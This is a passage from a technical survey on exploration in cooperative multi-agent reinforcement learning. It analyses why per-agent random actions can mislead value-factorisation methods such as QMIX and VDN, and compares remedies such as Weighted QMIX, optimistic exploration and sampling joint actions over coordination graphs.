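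The experiments covered star-shaped networks of 3 to 15 machines and networks of connected rings with 6 to 18 machines. Each experiment was repeated with ten separate sets of samples, and the learned policies were tested over 100-step runs. They performed about as well as those from a linear program that used the exact model of the network, and close to the theoretical best. For 18 machines, the 10,800 samples could include at most about 4% of the 262,144 joint actions, but each pair of neighbours tried each of its four combinations of actions about 2,700 times.

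The result supports the coverage argument, but Guestrin and colleagues built the learner's input functions from the known model to make the comparison with the linear program fair. A team without a model would have to find suitable functions as well as fit their weights. The task also suits random play, because a badly timed reboot loses one job and the network keeps running. If three machines had needed rebooting at the same moment, random play would have had to cover combinations of three actions.

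### What StarCraft II shows about plain noise

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is the best-known test of these methods. Rashid and colleagues built it from 14 battles like those they had used in 2018. Teams have 2 to 27 agents, and each agent has 7 to 70 actions, though it can attack only enemies within range. Training pauses every 10,000 steps for 32 test battles without random actions, so the random actions taken in training affect the win rate only through what the agents learned.

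With per-agent randomisation and the annealing schedule above, QMIX won more than 95% of test battles on all five maps that Rashid and colleagues class as easy. No method did well on the five hardest maps, and only QMIX made meaningful progress, on two of them. Rashid and colleagues suspect that exploration is the bottleneck on many of these maps, but they did not test this by varying the exploration, so the shared failures could have other causes. All the value-based methods used the same schedule, so the differences between them come from the form of the value and the information used in training.

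Random actions in a large team do not always prevent learning. On one map with 24 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, at least one agent acts at random in 71% of steps. Independent Q-learning, which has the least protection against teammates' random moves, easily found a winning strategy there, while the other methods struggled and their results varied a lot between runs.

The effect of exploration is clearer in the 2018 experiments. VDN and the independent learners soon learned to attack the first enemy they saw, a fairly good strategy. Their win rates then dropped quickly, because exploration led the agents to move around instead of just firing. VDN eventually learned to combine small movements with firing, but the independent learners never recovered their initial strategy.

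SMAC's default reward also makes exploration easier than in many other tasks. The team earns reward for damage, more for each kill and a bonus for winning, so a single unit that attacks at random gets useful feedback at once. Rashid and colleagues also provide a reward of only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but they encourage researchers to use the default. Good results with the default reward are therefore weak evidence that separate random actions by each agent would be enough when several agents must act together before the team earns anything.

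Team-level draws would be most worth trying with the smallest teams. On one SMAC map, two agents face 64 enemies and have up to 70 actions each. If all actions were available, a particular pair of non-greedy actions would come up at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ about once in two million steps with per-agent draws, and once in 98,000 with a team-level draw. The 27-agent battle has too many joint actions for uniform team-level draws, and Rashid and colleagues list finding better multi-agent exploration than ε-greedy as an open problem.

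## Why separate random actions can teach a monotonic team value the wrong choice

A team can try the best joint action now and then and still fail to learn it, because a monotonic team value can lose the result. Such a value must rank each agent's actions in the same order whatever its teammates do. Separate random actions make the loss more likely, because they mostly combine one agent's part of the best joint action with the wrong actions from its teammates.

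### A game with a safe action

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, a paper that also proposes a method for joint exploration, analyse a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Any joint action that includes C earns 10. The best joint action is A, A, but an agent that plays A earns nothing if its partner plays B.

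Suppose the training data contain all nine joint actions equally often. The closest sum of utilities then values each joint action at its row mean plus its column mean minus the mean of the whole table. The row means are 6.8 for A, 6.67 for B and 10 for C, the column means are the same, and the overall mean is 7.82. The sum therefore gives A, A a value of $6.8 + 6.8 - 7.82 = 5.78$ and C, C a value of $10 + 10 - 7.82 = 12.18$. The table compares this sum with the closest monotonic value and with the values that QMIX learned from evenly spread data:

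| Joint action | Payoff | Closest sum | Closest monotonic value | Learned by QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10.4 | 5.78 | 10.1 | 6.08 |
| A, B | 0 | 5.64 | 3.33 | 6.08 |
| B, A | 0 | 5.64 | 3.33 | 6.00 |
| B, B | 10 | 5.51 | 3.33 | 5.99 |
| A, C | 10 | 8.98 | 10.1 | 8.95 |
| C, A | 10 | 8.98 | 10.1 | 8.99 |
| B, C | 10 | 8.84 | 10 | 8.87 |
| C, B | 10 | 8.84 | 10 | 8.99 |
| C, C | 10 | 12.18 | 10.1 | 11.87 |

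The QMIX network learned almost the same values as the closest sum. Its squared errors total 115.6, compared with 114.7 for that sum and 66.8 for the closest monotonic value. Learning the closest monotonic value would not have changed the agents' choice. It gives A, A and C, C the same value, but it values C, B above A, B, which is possible only if agent 1's utility is higher for C than for A. The same holds for agent 2, so both agents would still play C.

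The team loses only 0.4 here, but the same mistake can lose it much more. If the team value is a sum of the agents' values and the data are spread evenly over the joint actions, the agents prefer C until the payoff for A, A exceeds 20, twice the safe payoff.

### Relative overgeneralisation under ε-greedy play

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the closest sum for any data in which the agents choose their actions independently and every joint action has a positive probability. For one state, with $y$ as the target that the value should match, agent $i$'s utility is

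$$Q_i(a_i) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid a_i\,] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\,] + w_i,$$

where the $w_i$ are arbitrary constants that add up to zero. Only the first term depends on the agent's action. Each agent therefore ranks its actions by the average payoff they bring, given how often its teammates play each of theirs.

Per-agent randomisation produces exactly this kind of data. If the greedy joint action is C, C, agent 1's partner plays A and B with probability $\varepsilon/3$ each and C otherwise. Agent 1's average payoffs are then

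$$\text{A: } \tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}(10.4) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}(0) + \big(1 - \tfrac{2\varepsilon}{3}\big)(10) = 10 - 3.2\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{C: } 10.$$

Action A looks worse than C for every positive $\varepsilon$ because only one of the partner's actions makes A worthwhile, but its value is averaged over all of them. This is the simplest form of relative overgeneralisation.

The team does try the best joint action, A, A, because at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ both agents randomly pick A together about once in 3,600 steps. A table with an entry for every joint action would record the payoff of 10.4 and, after enough such steps, switch to A, A. An additive team value instead splits the payoff between the two agents' utilities for A, where the equally frequent zeros from A, B and B, A outweigh it. Agent 1's average for A exceeds its average for C only if its partner plays A more than 25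 times as often as B, but uniform random choices make A and B equally frequent.

The result also depends on where the team starts. If the greedy joint action is already A, A, action A averages $10.4 - 3.6\,\varepsilon$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Average for A, partner mostly plays C | Average for A, partner mostly plays A | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.84 | 10.22 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.68 | 10.04 | 10 |
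| 0.2 | 9.36 | 9.68 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8.40 | 8.60 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.80 | 6.80 | 10 |

A team that plays A, A keeps doing so while $\varepsilon$ is below 1/9. Above that, the agents' random actions make C look better, and the team abandons A, A, the best joint action. Annealing $\varepsilon$ does not help a team that starts from random play. At $\varepsilon = 1$ C looks much better than A, so the agents settle on C, C. By the time $\varepsilon$ falls below 1/9, the first column of averages applies, and A's average never reaches C's.

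Engineering problems can have a similar structure. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses a game in which two agents each look after one component of a redundant system and choose between repairing it and doing nothing. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each repair costs 1 and that the system fails, at a cost of 10, if neither agent repairs. It is best if exactly one agent repairs. But on data spread evenly over the joint actions, repairing costs the team 1.5 on average and doing nothing costs 5.5, so both agents repair, which costs 2 instead of 1. The agents choose wrongly because each one's best choice depends on what the other does at the same moment, not because the best joint action is risky.

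### MAVEN's two theorems

Mahajan and colleagues extend the 3×3 game to $n$ agents with $k \ge 3$ actions each. One joint action, in a corner of the payoff table, pays $R + \delta$. The $b$ joint actions nearest to it pay 0, and the remaining $a$ pay $R$, where

$$b = \sum_{s=1}^{k-2} \binom{n+s-1}{s}, \qquad a = k^n - (b+1).$$

In the 3×3 game, $b = 2$, $a = 6$, $R = 10$ and $\delta = 0.4$.

Theorem 1 assumes uniform visitation, meaning that the data contain every joint action equally often. QMIX then learns a policy that falls short of the optimum by $\delta$, however long it trains, for any

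$$0 < \delta \le R\left[\sqrt{\frac{a(b+1)}{a+b}} - 1\right].$$

For the 3×3 game the bound is $0.5R$, so QMIX would still choose a payoff of 10 if A, A had a payoff of 15. The theorem treats QMIX as an exact least-squares fit. Its proof compares only two patterns of fit, one in which the best joint action has the highest value and one in which the safe payoffs do. The closest monotonic value in the table above follows neither pattern, so the proof is incomplete, but the conclusion holds for this game because both agents still play C.

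Theorem 2 replaces uniform visitation with ε-greedy play in which $\varepsilon$ decreases over time. Let $v = \varepsilon(T)$ be its value at the end of a budget of $T$ steps. The theorem states that QMIX learns the suboptimal policy with probability at least

$$1 - \Big(e^{-Tv^2/2} + (k^n-1)\,e^{-Tv^2/(2(k^n-1)^2)}\Big),$$

for any

$$0 < \delta \le R\left[\sqrt{a\Big(\frac{vb}{2(1 - v/2)(a+b)} + 1\Big)} - 1\right].$$

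The proof assumes data favorable to QMIX, in which the team plays the best joint action with probability $1 - v$ and spreads its other steps evenly over the remaining joint actions. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed budget, more exploration makes QMIX less likely to learn the best joint action. In the 3×3 game, the lower bound on the probability of failure rises above zero after about 1,100 steps if $v = 0.5$, but only after about 106,000 steps if $v = 0.05$. They attribute this to the monotonic network being unable to retain the true value of a joint action that currently looks poor. However, a higher lower bound on the probability of failure does not prove that failure is more likely.

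The printed range for $\delta$ is also wrong. At $v = 0.05$ it implies that QMIX would not choose a joint action that is worth almost 2.5 times the safe payoff and makes up 95% of the data, but the closest monotonic value would rank that action first. The proof's equations give $a/(a+b)$ under the square root, where the theorem has $a$. With this correction the square root stays below 1 for every $\varepsilon$, so no positive $\delta$ qualifies and the theorem is vacuous.

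The averages above show, without the theorem, that more exploration can hurt when the team value is a sum of the agents' values. A team that plays A, A keeps doing so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but stops at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

### The climb game: when the value can represent everything

The wrong choice in the 3×3 game comes from fitting a restricted value to unhelpful data. *MESA* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2024) isolates the effect of the data by studying a value that can represent every payoff. In its climb game, each of $n$ agents has $U$ actions, one of which is special. The team earns 1 if every agent plays the special action, $1 - \delta$ if none does, and 0 otherwise.

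For two agents, they model the team value as a quadratic function with a separate term for each pair of actions, in addition to a term for each agent's own action. A prior, which pulls the pairwise terms towards zero, represents the assumption that a network learns interactions more slowly than separate effects. They then ask how many samples the learner needs before the best joint action has the highest estimated value. With $|\mathcal{A}| = U^2$ joint actions, the results are:

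| Exploration | Samples needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | at least proportional to $\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert/\delta$ | $\delta \le 1/6$, $U \ge 3$ |
| ε-greedy, fixed $\varepsilon \le 1/2$ | at least proportional to $\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert/(\delta\varepsilon)$ | $\delta \le 1/32$, $U \ge 4$, noise not too small |
| ε-greedy, $\varepsilon = 1/t$ at step $t$ | exponential in $\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert/\delta$ | same |
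| Both agents always play the same random action | a constant number | none on $\delta$ |

A smaller $\delta$ makes learning harder because the safe payoffs are closer to the best one. If $\delta = 1$, so that the other joint actions have a payoff of zero, uniform exploration needs only a constant number of samples.

ε-greedy does worse than uniform exploration because the learner starts by preferring a safe joint action, and its greedy steps then add more data about the safe payoffs. The proof covers a milder case than separate random actions. Its frequencies are those of team-level randomisation, in which the special joint action comes up with probability $\varepsilon/U^2$. If each agent draws separately, the probability falls to $\varepsilon^2/U^2$.

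With 10 actions per agent, $\delta = 1/32$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a prior as wide as the noise, the criterion in the proof requires about 4,900 samples under uniform exploration, 100,000 under team-level randomisation and 2 million under per-agent randomisation. The last two figures are rough, because the criterion assumes that the learner's estimates are the same for all the safe joint actions, while ε-greedy mostly visits one of them.

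The last row of the table shows how much prior knowledge can help. If both agents always play the same random action, they try the special joint action once in ten steps and never earn 0. But this only works if the designer knows that the best joint action is a matching one. Zhang and colleagues therefore train their exploration policies on related tasks, to learn which joint actions tend to earn high rewards. In their tests on 10-action climb games with $\delta = 0.5$, the comparison methods, including QMIX and MAVEN, were stuck at the safe reward in almost all the one-step games.

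### Weighted QMIX: changing what the loss emphasises

One reply leaves the random actions as they are and changes how much each joint action counts. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, describe QMIX as two operations. It first computes a target for each joint action and then finds the monotonic value closest to those targets. In an exact version all joint actions count equally. In the deep version, each one counts in proportion to how often it appears in the replay buffer, so the exploration schedule decides which errors matter. Weighted QMIX adds a weight $w$ of its own:

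$$\min_{q \text{ monotonic}} \; \sum_{\mathbf{a}} w(s, \mathbf{a})\,\big(Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - q(s, \mathbf{a})\big)^2$$

Rashid and colleagues propose two ways of setting the weight, both with a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

- Central weighting gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and all others $\alpha$.
- Optimistic weighting gives a weight of 1 to every joint action that the monotonic value currently underestimates, and $\alpha$ to the rest. An underestimated joint action might turn out to be the best one.

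They prove that, if $\alpha$ is small enough, either weighting yields a monotonic value whose greedy joint action is the correct one. This condition is very strict, requiring $\alpha$ to be below about 1/6,000 for the 3×3 game.

The proof for central weighting also does not account for ties, and the 3×3 game is a counterexample. However small $\alpha$ is, the closest fit gives (A, A), (A, C), (C, A) and (C, C) the same value, just under 10.4. It still gives (C, B) a higher value than (A, B), so each agent's utility remains higher for C and the team earns 10. Optimistic weighting works here because it gives full weight to (B, B), which that fit underestimates. Correcting this error raises the value of (A, B) to almost 10, which removes C's advantage over A.

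A practical algorithm does not know the true value of each joint action, so Weighted QMIX learns a second value, $\hat{Q}^*$, with an unrestricted mixing network. The monotonic value proposes the next joint action, because it is easy to maximise, and $\hat{Q}^*$ evaluates it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}^*\big(s', \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{a}')\big)$$

Both values train on this target, but the weights apply only to the monotonic one. In the practical version of central weighting, a joint action gets full weight if it is the current greedy action or if its target exceeds $\hat{Q}^*$'s estimate for the greedy action.

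Rashid and colleagues tested both versions of Weighted QMIX on the hunting game from the work on Deep Coordination Graphs, with a penalty of 2. Both solved it, and faster than QTRAN, while QMIX and QPLEX failed. QPLEX can represent the necessary values, so its failure means that a more flexible value is not enough by itself. QMIX also failed with only the weights or only $\hat{Q}^*$, so Weighted QMIX needed both parts.

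In StarCraft II, Rashid and colleagues tested longer exploration by annealing $\varepsilon$ over a million steps instead of the usual 50,000. With this schedule, both versions of Weighted QMIX clearly outperformed every other method on two of the easier maps. On a map with 24 agents, both versions learned to win under either schedule, while QMIX did not. On one very hard map, learning required the longer exploration, and only Weighted QMIX benefited from it.

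The corridor map, where six units face 24, is the exception. Only QMIX with the longer exploration schedule won any battles there, so more exploration helped a monotonic value. Weighted QMIX did much better on this map after a change to the network for $\hat{Q}^*$, which suggests that this network was partly responsible for its earlier losses.

The proofs require a tiny $\alpha$, but the experiments used 0.1 in the hunting game and 0.5 or 0.75 in StarCraft II, where low values made performance considerably worse, so the guarantees do not explain the results. Weighting also works only on joint actions that the team has tried, so the agents' separate random actions still have to produce the best joint action often enough.

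### Optimistic ε-greedy: changing which actions the agents try

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same observation, that frequency in the buffer acts as a weight, but changes the frequencies. Each agent still explores separately with probability $\varepsilon$, but it then favours actions that have been part of a good result instead of picking uniformly.

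Each agent has a second network that estimates the highest return its action can bring. Training adds up the agents' estimates and gives full weight to the error when the target is above the sum, but a smaller weight when it is below (0.01 in the small games and 0.5 in StarCraft II). To explore, an agent scales its estimates to a range from 0 to $\beta$ and turns them into probabilities with a softmax, so actions with higher estimates are more likely. $\beta$ grows from 0 during training, so exploration starts out uniform and becomes more selective.

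Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version, the estimates converge to the maximum return if the teammates play their parts of the best joint action with some fixed positive probability. Random rewards inflate these estimates, as they do in distributed Q-learning, but here the inflation affects only which actions the agents try, not the values they act on.

The 3×3 game shows roughly how selective exploration must be. Suppose the scaling gives A the value $\beta$ and the other two actions 0. An exploring agent then picks A $e^{\beta}$ times as often as B. For a sum of utilities to learn the right choice, this ratio must exceed 25, so $\beta$ must exceed 3.2. Zhang and colleagues used a maximum of 2 in their hunting game and 1 in StarCraft II. With those settings, a sum would still learn the wrong choice in this game, where the best payoff is only slightly better than the safe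 one.

Their main test game, which Son and colleagues introduced with QTRAN, has a larger gap. Two agents earn 8 if both play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When the team value is a sum of the agents' values, A looks better than the alternatives if the partner plays it in more than 37.5% of steps. Uniform exploration over the three actions gives 33.3%, so a modest bias toward A is enough to make it look best. Zhang and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ at 1 throughout, so the standard methods trained on uniform data. VDN and QMIX both chose wrongly, and QMIX valued A, A at −7.76. With optimistic exploration, both methods valued A, A at 7.8 and chose it.

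In a hunting game with penalties of 2 and 4, VDN and QMIX with optimistic exploration learned fastest and earned the highest returns. Plain QMIX ended with zero return because its agents avoided hunting altogether, and plain VDN succeeded only with the smaller penalty. Weighted QMIX and QTRAN also solved the game, but more slowly. At the higher penalty, QMIX still failed when noise was added to its values or when agents received a bonus reward for surprising outcomes. On six StarCraft II maps, QMIX with optimistic exploration won about as often as the other methods or more often, and it usually learned faster.

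These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of exploration, because the optimistic variants also learn an unrestricted value for their targets, as Weighted QMIX does, while plain VDN and QMIX do not. Exploration probably accounts for much of the gain in the hunting game, since Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX with such a value added still did not solve the game with ordinary random actions.

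### A test that separates the value from the data

When a team settles on a poor joint action, a practitioner needs to know whether to change the team value or the exploration. Training on evenly spread data helps show which one caused the problem. Rashid and colleagues (2018) used such data in their two-step game. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) did the same in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* when comparing network architectures on a series of one-step games.

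The test has four steps:

1. Pick one decision that the team gets wrong and few enough agents that every joint action can be listed. Three agents with five actions each have 125.
2. Estimate the payoff of each joint action by running it in the simulator several times, with the same behaviour afterwards.
3. Train the value on this fixed table, with every joint action equally often in each batch, from several random starting points.
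4. Compare the joint action that the agents choose with the best one in the table.

If the agents choose correctly when trained on uniform data but not in normal training, the problem is the data. For example, the matching game gives a reward of 10 for left, left and 8 for right, right. VDN chooses correctly on uniform data, but if the team starts out choosing right, right, training on ε-greedy data leads it to keep choosing right for any $\varepsilon$ below 8/9. In such cases, the designer should change how the team explores and does not need a more flexible value.

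If the agents still choose wrongly, as in the 3×3 game, more uniform exploration will not help. The likely cause is the value class. Remedies include reweighting the loss, using a more flexible value such as QPLEX, and adding payoffs for pairs of agents. Reweighting can work without a larger class because a monotonic value can always rank the best joint action first, though a least-squares fit with equal weights may rank another one first.

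A wrong choice can also come from training that stops at a poor solution. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid and colleagues present the game with payoffs 8, −12 and 0 as a case where even an exact fit fails, with a value of −12 for every joint action that includes A and 0 for the rest. The squared errors of that fit add up to 400. A monotonic value of 8 for A, A and −6 for everything else ranks A, A first, and its squared errors add up to only 288. The total is about 320 for the values that QMIX learned in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, so training had stopped at a worse fit than a monotonic value allows. With optimistic exploration, QMIX learned 7.8 for A, A and about −6.1 to −6.4 for the rest, which is nearly the closest fit.

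The designer should therefore compare the trained error with the lowest possible error. For a sum, the lowest error can be calculated directly from the row and column means. For a monotonic value and two agents with three actions each, the designer can find the closest fit for each of the 36 ways to rank the agents' actions, which is a small convex problem each time, and take the one with the lowest error. If that fit has the right greedy joint action, the value class is adequate, and the designer should examine the network's starting point or training.

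The test can also mislead if the network does not enforce IGM. Hu and colleagues report that QMIX without its monotonicity constraint, which can fit any payoff table exactly, also chose wrongly on uniform data. Many exact fits exist in that case, and in some of them the agents' individual best actions do not form the best joint action. Uniform data do not favour the fits in which they do. A failure then reflects the missing link between the agents' utilities and the team value, even though the team value may be exact.

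The fixed table of payoffs in step 3 also avoids the runaway values that VDN and QMIX can learn from uniform data over several time steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the team value is a sum of utilities, data collected by the current policy guarantee a stable solution and make learning converge if it starts close enough to the optimal values. Uniform data are therefore useful for diagnosing a single decision but can be a poor choice for training on the full task.

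## Exploring when the joint action comes from an inference procedure

Payoffs for pairs of agents avoid the problem of the last section, because the team can record the payoff for each combination of two actions. But variable elimination and max-plus return actions that fit together, so if an agent then randomises its own action, the team carries out a joint action that the procedure did not output. Randomising inside the procedure solves this, because the exploratory actions then also fit together.

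### Random actions added after the choice

The cost of such mismatches is easy to see in the 12-agent game of Kok and Vlassis, where an edge pays nothing if only one of its two agents plays its half of the edge's special pair. Their example of one edge's payoffs is:

| | Agent j plays 1 | Agent j plays 2 | Agent j plays 3 | Agent j plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent i plays 1 | 9.155 | 0 | 9.293 | 0.196 |
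| Agent i plays 2 | 7.651 | 0 | 2.872 | 1.287 |
| Agent i plays 3 | 0 | 12.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent i plays 4 | 4.536 | 0 | 1.581 | 8.138 |

The best pair is (3, 2), in which agent i plays 3 and agent j plays 2. It earns 12.02, and if only one agent changes its action, the edge earns 0. Suppose the team has learned these payoffs and explores by per-agent randomisation with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Each agent keeps its action with probability $0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85$, so the team plays (3, 2) in 72% of steps. Exactly one agent deviates in 25.5% of steps, and the edge then earns 0. Both deviate in the remaining 2.25%, which is spread over nine pairs. A good alternative such as (1, 3), which earns 9.29, therefore comes up in only 0.25% of steps.

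Per-agent randomisation therefore tries each of the six worthless pairs 17 times as often as it tries (1, 3). Over 10,000 steps, the team would test each worthless pair about 425 times and each alternative about 25 times. A few of the 425 trials are useful, and the rest only confirm that the payoff is zero. The average payoff falls from 12.02 to 8.80.

With only two agents, a single draw for the whole team already solves most of this problem. At the same $\varepsilon$, the pair is still played in 81% of steps, the worthless pairs in 7.5%, and each alternative in 1.25%, and the average payoff is 10.3.

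Kok and Vlassis do not state whether they used one exploration draw for the whole team or a separate draw for each agent, but the results of their sensor-tracking task suggest a single draw. Eight sensors must hit two targets three times each, which takes three steps if nothing goes wrong, and the hand-written policy explored with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as the learners did. If one draw decides for everyone, 80% of steps go as planned and an episode should take about $3/0.8 = 3.75$ steps, close to the 3.752 they measured. With separate draws, the team would hit a given target in only about 67% of steps, so hitting just one target three times would take about 4.5 steps.

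A single draw for the team is no longer enough when a good alternative requires many agents to change at once. In the four-agent ring used earlier to illustrate variable elimination, the best joint action is A, A, B, B with a value of 15, and the second-best is B, B, A, A with 12. All four agents must switch to move between them, and a switch by any one agent from the best joint action lowers the value by between 5 and 8. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the team plays B, B, A, A once in 10,000 steps if each agent randomises separately, and once in 80 steps if a single draw is made for the team. In a ring of ten agents, a single draw would produce a particular joint action only about once in 5,000 steps.

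### Sampling a joint action by elimination

The distribution that turned the greedy joint action into the most probable assignment can also supply exploratory actions. Guestrin and colleagues described in 2002 how to draw a joint action from it. It is a softmax over joint actions, here with a temperature $T$ added:

$$p(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{e^{Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a})/T}}{\sum_{\mathbf{b}} e^{Q_{tot}(\mathbf{b})/T}}$$

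Their version is the case $T = 1$. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, and as $T$ approaches 0 the draw becomes the greedy joint action. The denominator sums over all joint actions, but the team can compute it without enumerating them by removing agents from the graph one at a time, as in variable elimination. The only changes are that each agent sums over its own actions instead of maximizing, and on the way back draws an action at random instead of playing its best response.

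On the ring with $T = 2$, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Agent 4 computes $f_4(a_2, a_3) = \sum_{a_4} e^{[Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)]/2}$ for each combination of its neighbours' actions. The results are 16.7 for A, A, then 56.2 for A, B, 13.8 for B, A and 11.9 for B, B.
2. Agent 3 multiplies this table by $e^{Q_3(a_1,a_3)/2}$ and adds over its own actions. This gives a table over the actions of agents 1 and 2, with entries 279.6, 76.0, 179.4 and 114.1 in the same order.
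3. Agent 2 multiplies by $e^{Q_1(a_1,a_2)/2}$ and adds over its own actions, which leaves 2,142 for agent 1 playing A and 807 for B.
4. Agent 1 draws A with probability $2{,}142/(2{,}142 + 807)$, or 73%, and announces its draw.
5. Agent 2 draws from its own terms given that announcement. After an A it picks A with probability 96%, and after a B it picks B with probability 63%. Agents 3 and 4 follow in the same way, each knowing the draws of its neighbours.

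The team plays the best joint action in 61% of steps, close to the 66% that per-agent randomisation gives at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. But it plays the second-best joint action, (B, B, A, A), in 13.7% of steps, compared with 0.01% under per-agent randomisation.

For the 4×4 payoffs at the same temperature, the draw picks the best pair about 55% of the time, (1, 3) 14%, (1, 1) 13% and (4, 4) 8%. It picks one of the six worthless pairs 0.8% of the time. The team therefore learns far more about the good alternatives than it does with separate random actions, and its average payoff while exploring is also higher, at 10.4.

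The backward pass is essential because it makes the agents' random choices depend on one another. Having each agent compute the probability of its own actions and draw independently would save a round of messages, but it would lose this dependence, even though each agent's actions would still have the right distribution. In the 4×4 example, agent i plays 3 with probability 56% and agent j plays 2 with probability 56%, so independent draws would produce the best pair in only 31% of steps. In 49% of steps, exactly one agent would play its part of the best pair, about twice as often as with per-agent randomisation.

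Guestrin and colleagues proposed this sampler mainly to convert a learned value function into a random policy, rather than to explore. A policy-search method could then improve that policy by following a gradient to adjust the probabilities of actions, and the same kind of elimination computes that gradient. Their experiments used only the batch method that learns from purely random data, so they never ran the sampler, and its advantage in the two examples above comes only from arithmetic.

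### Noise on the payoffs before max-sum

Exact sampling needs elimination, which takes too much computation on dense graphs. A simpler scheme adds random noise to the entries of the payoff tables, runs max-sum on the noisy tables, and plays the resulting joint action. Each agent then responds to the same noisy payoffs as its neighbours.

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this scheme in a method called CG-CMARL. Their agents must earn reward while keeping some cost, such as collisions, low. Every pair of agents shares an edge, and one network with two outputs serves all the pairs. One output estimates the pair's contribution to the main reward, and the other estimates the constraint reward, which is negative when the two agents collide. A multiplier $\lambda$ weighs the two:

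$$Q_{aug} = Q_{prim} + \lambda\, Q_{cost}$$

At each training step, the method adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the combined table, then runs ten rounds of max-sum, mixing 30% of each old message into the new one to damp oscillations. The noise scale falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 100,000 steps. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that applying ε-greedy after max-sum selects the joint action would instead break coordination.

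They tested the method on Simple Spread, a simulation in which a number of agents must cover the same number of landmarks on a square without overlapping. Each agent has 25 possible moves. The comparison methods were independent Q-learning, QMIX, DCG, and two policy-gradient methods, MAPPO and a version of it that also learns a weight for collisions. For each method, the table gives the setting with the highest coverage, which is the share of landmarks with an agent nearby at the end of an episode, and the average number of colliding pairs per step at that setting:

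| Method | Coverage, 3 agents | Collisions, 3 agents | Coverage, 10 agents | Collisions, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-CMARL | 47.6% | 0.006 | 27.6% | 0.107 |
| DCG | 24.2% | 0.032 | 22.4% | 0.227 |
| Independent Q-learning | 20.6% | 0.052 | 16.7% | 0.209 |
| MAPPO | 10.9% | 0.008 | 17.4% | 0.039 |
| MAPPO with learned collision weight | 10.5% | 0.019 | 12.6% | 0.025 |
| QMIX | 7.8% | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.037 |

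With three agents, CG-CMARL covered about twice as many landmarks as the next best method, but its lead shrank as the team grew. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues write that their method matches or beats every baseline at any given level of safety, but their ten-agent results include an exception. One MAPPO setting reached 17.4% coverage with 0.039 collisions per step, and CG-CMARL had either more collisions or lower coverage at every tested value of $\lambda$. However, MAPPO's results varied a lot, and each figure averages only two training runs. The paper's discussion also reports 70–82% coverage for three agents, while coverage in its detailed results never exceeds 47.6%.

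These results don't show that the noise helped. No experiment isolates its effect by training the same system with the random choices made after max-sum, and the paper does not describe how the comparison methods explored. CG-CMARL also differs from DCG in several other ways. It trains each pair on a reward that measures how much each of the two agents adds to the team's coverage, and it computes each pair's target from that pair's own best actions instead of the team's. Either change could account for the gain. Weighing collisions at test time doesn't fully explain it, since the three-agent team did best with $\lambda = 0$, where the collision estimate doesn't affect the choice of actions.

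The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the differences between payoffs. If the scale is the standard deviation, then with noise of 0.9 on the 4×4 table, (3, 2) is still selected in about 97% of steps and (1, 3) in about 1.5%. At 0.05, selecting (1, 3) would require a draw 39 standard deviations from the mean, so exploration has stopped in practice. Multiplying all rewards by ten would have the same effect as dividing the noise by ten, whereas an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 gives the same probability of a random action whatever the rewards. The convergence proof of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assumes that every pair of agents tries every pair of actions infinitely often. Gaussian noise formally satisfies this because it is unbounded, but when the noise is small, a training run of practical length would not try every pair.

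The effective noise also grows with the number of neighbours. When one agent in a fully connected team of ten switches its action, nine payoffs change, and the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ times that of a single payoff entry. With three agents, the factor is 2.

If the noise instead comes from a Gumbel distribution with scale $T$, then on a single edge, adding it to each entry and taking the highest is exactly equivalent to a softmax draw at temperature $T$. Scale 2 would therefore reproduce the 55% and 14% above. The equivalence fails on larger graphs because the noise is added to each edge's entries, not to the values of whole joint actions.

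Continuous noise on the payoffs also makes ties between joint actions practically impossible, so the agents don't have to break them by announcing their choices in a fixed order. If two agents earn 10 for both going left or both going right, the noise makes one of the two slightly better, and both agents choose it. They must use the same noisy table, because if each adds its own noise, they can choose different directions.

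### Confidence bounds carried through elimination

The softmax and the noise do not account for how well each payoff is known, so a pair of actions that the team has tried a thousand times gets as much exploration as one with the same estimate that it has tried once. Bandit methods, designed for decision problems with a single repeating state, direct exploration to where the estimates are uncertain. Bandit theory measures performance by regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best joint action.

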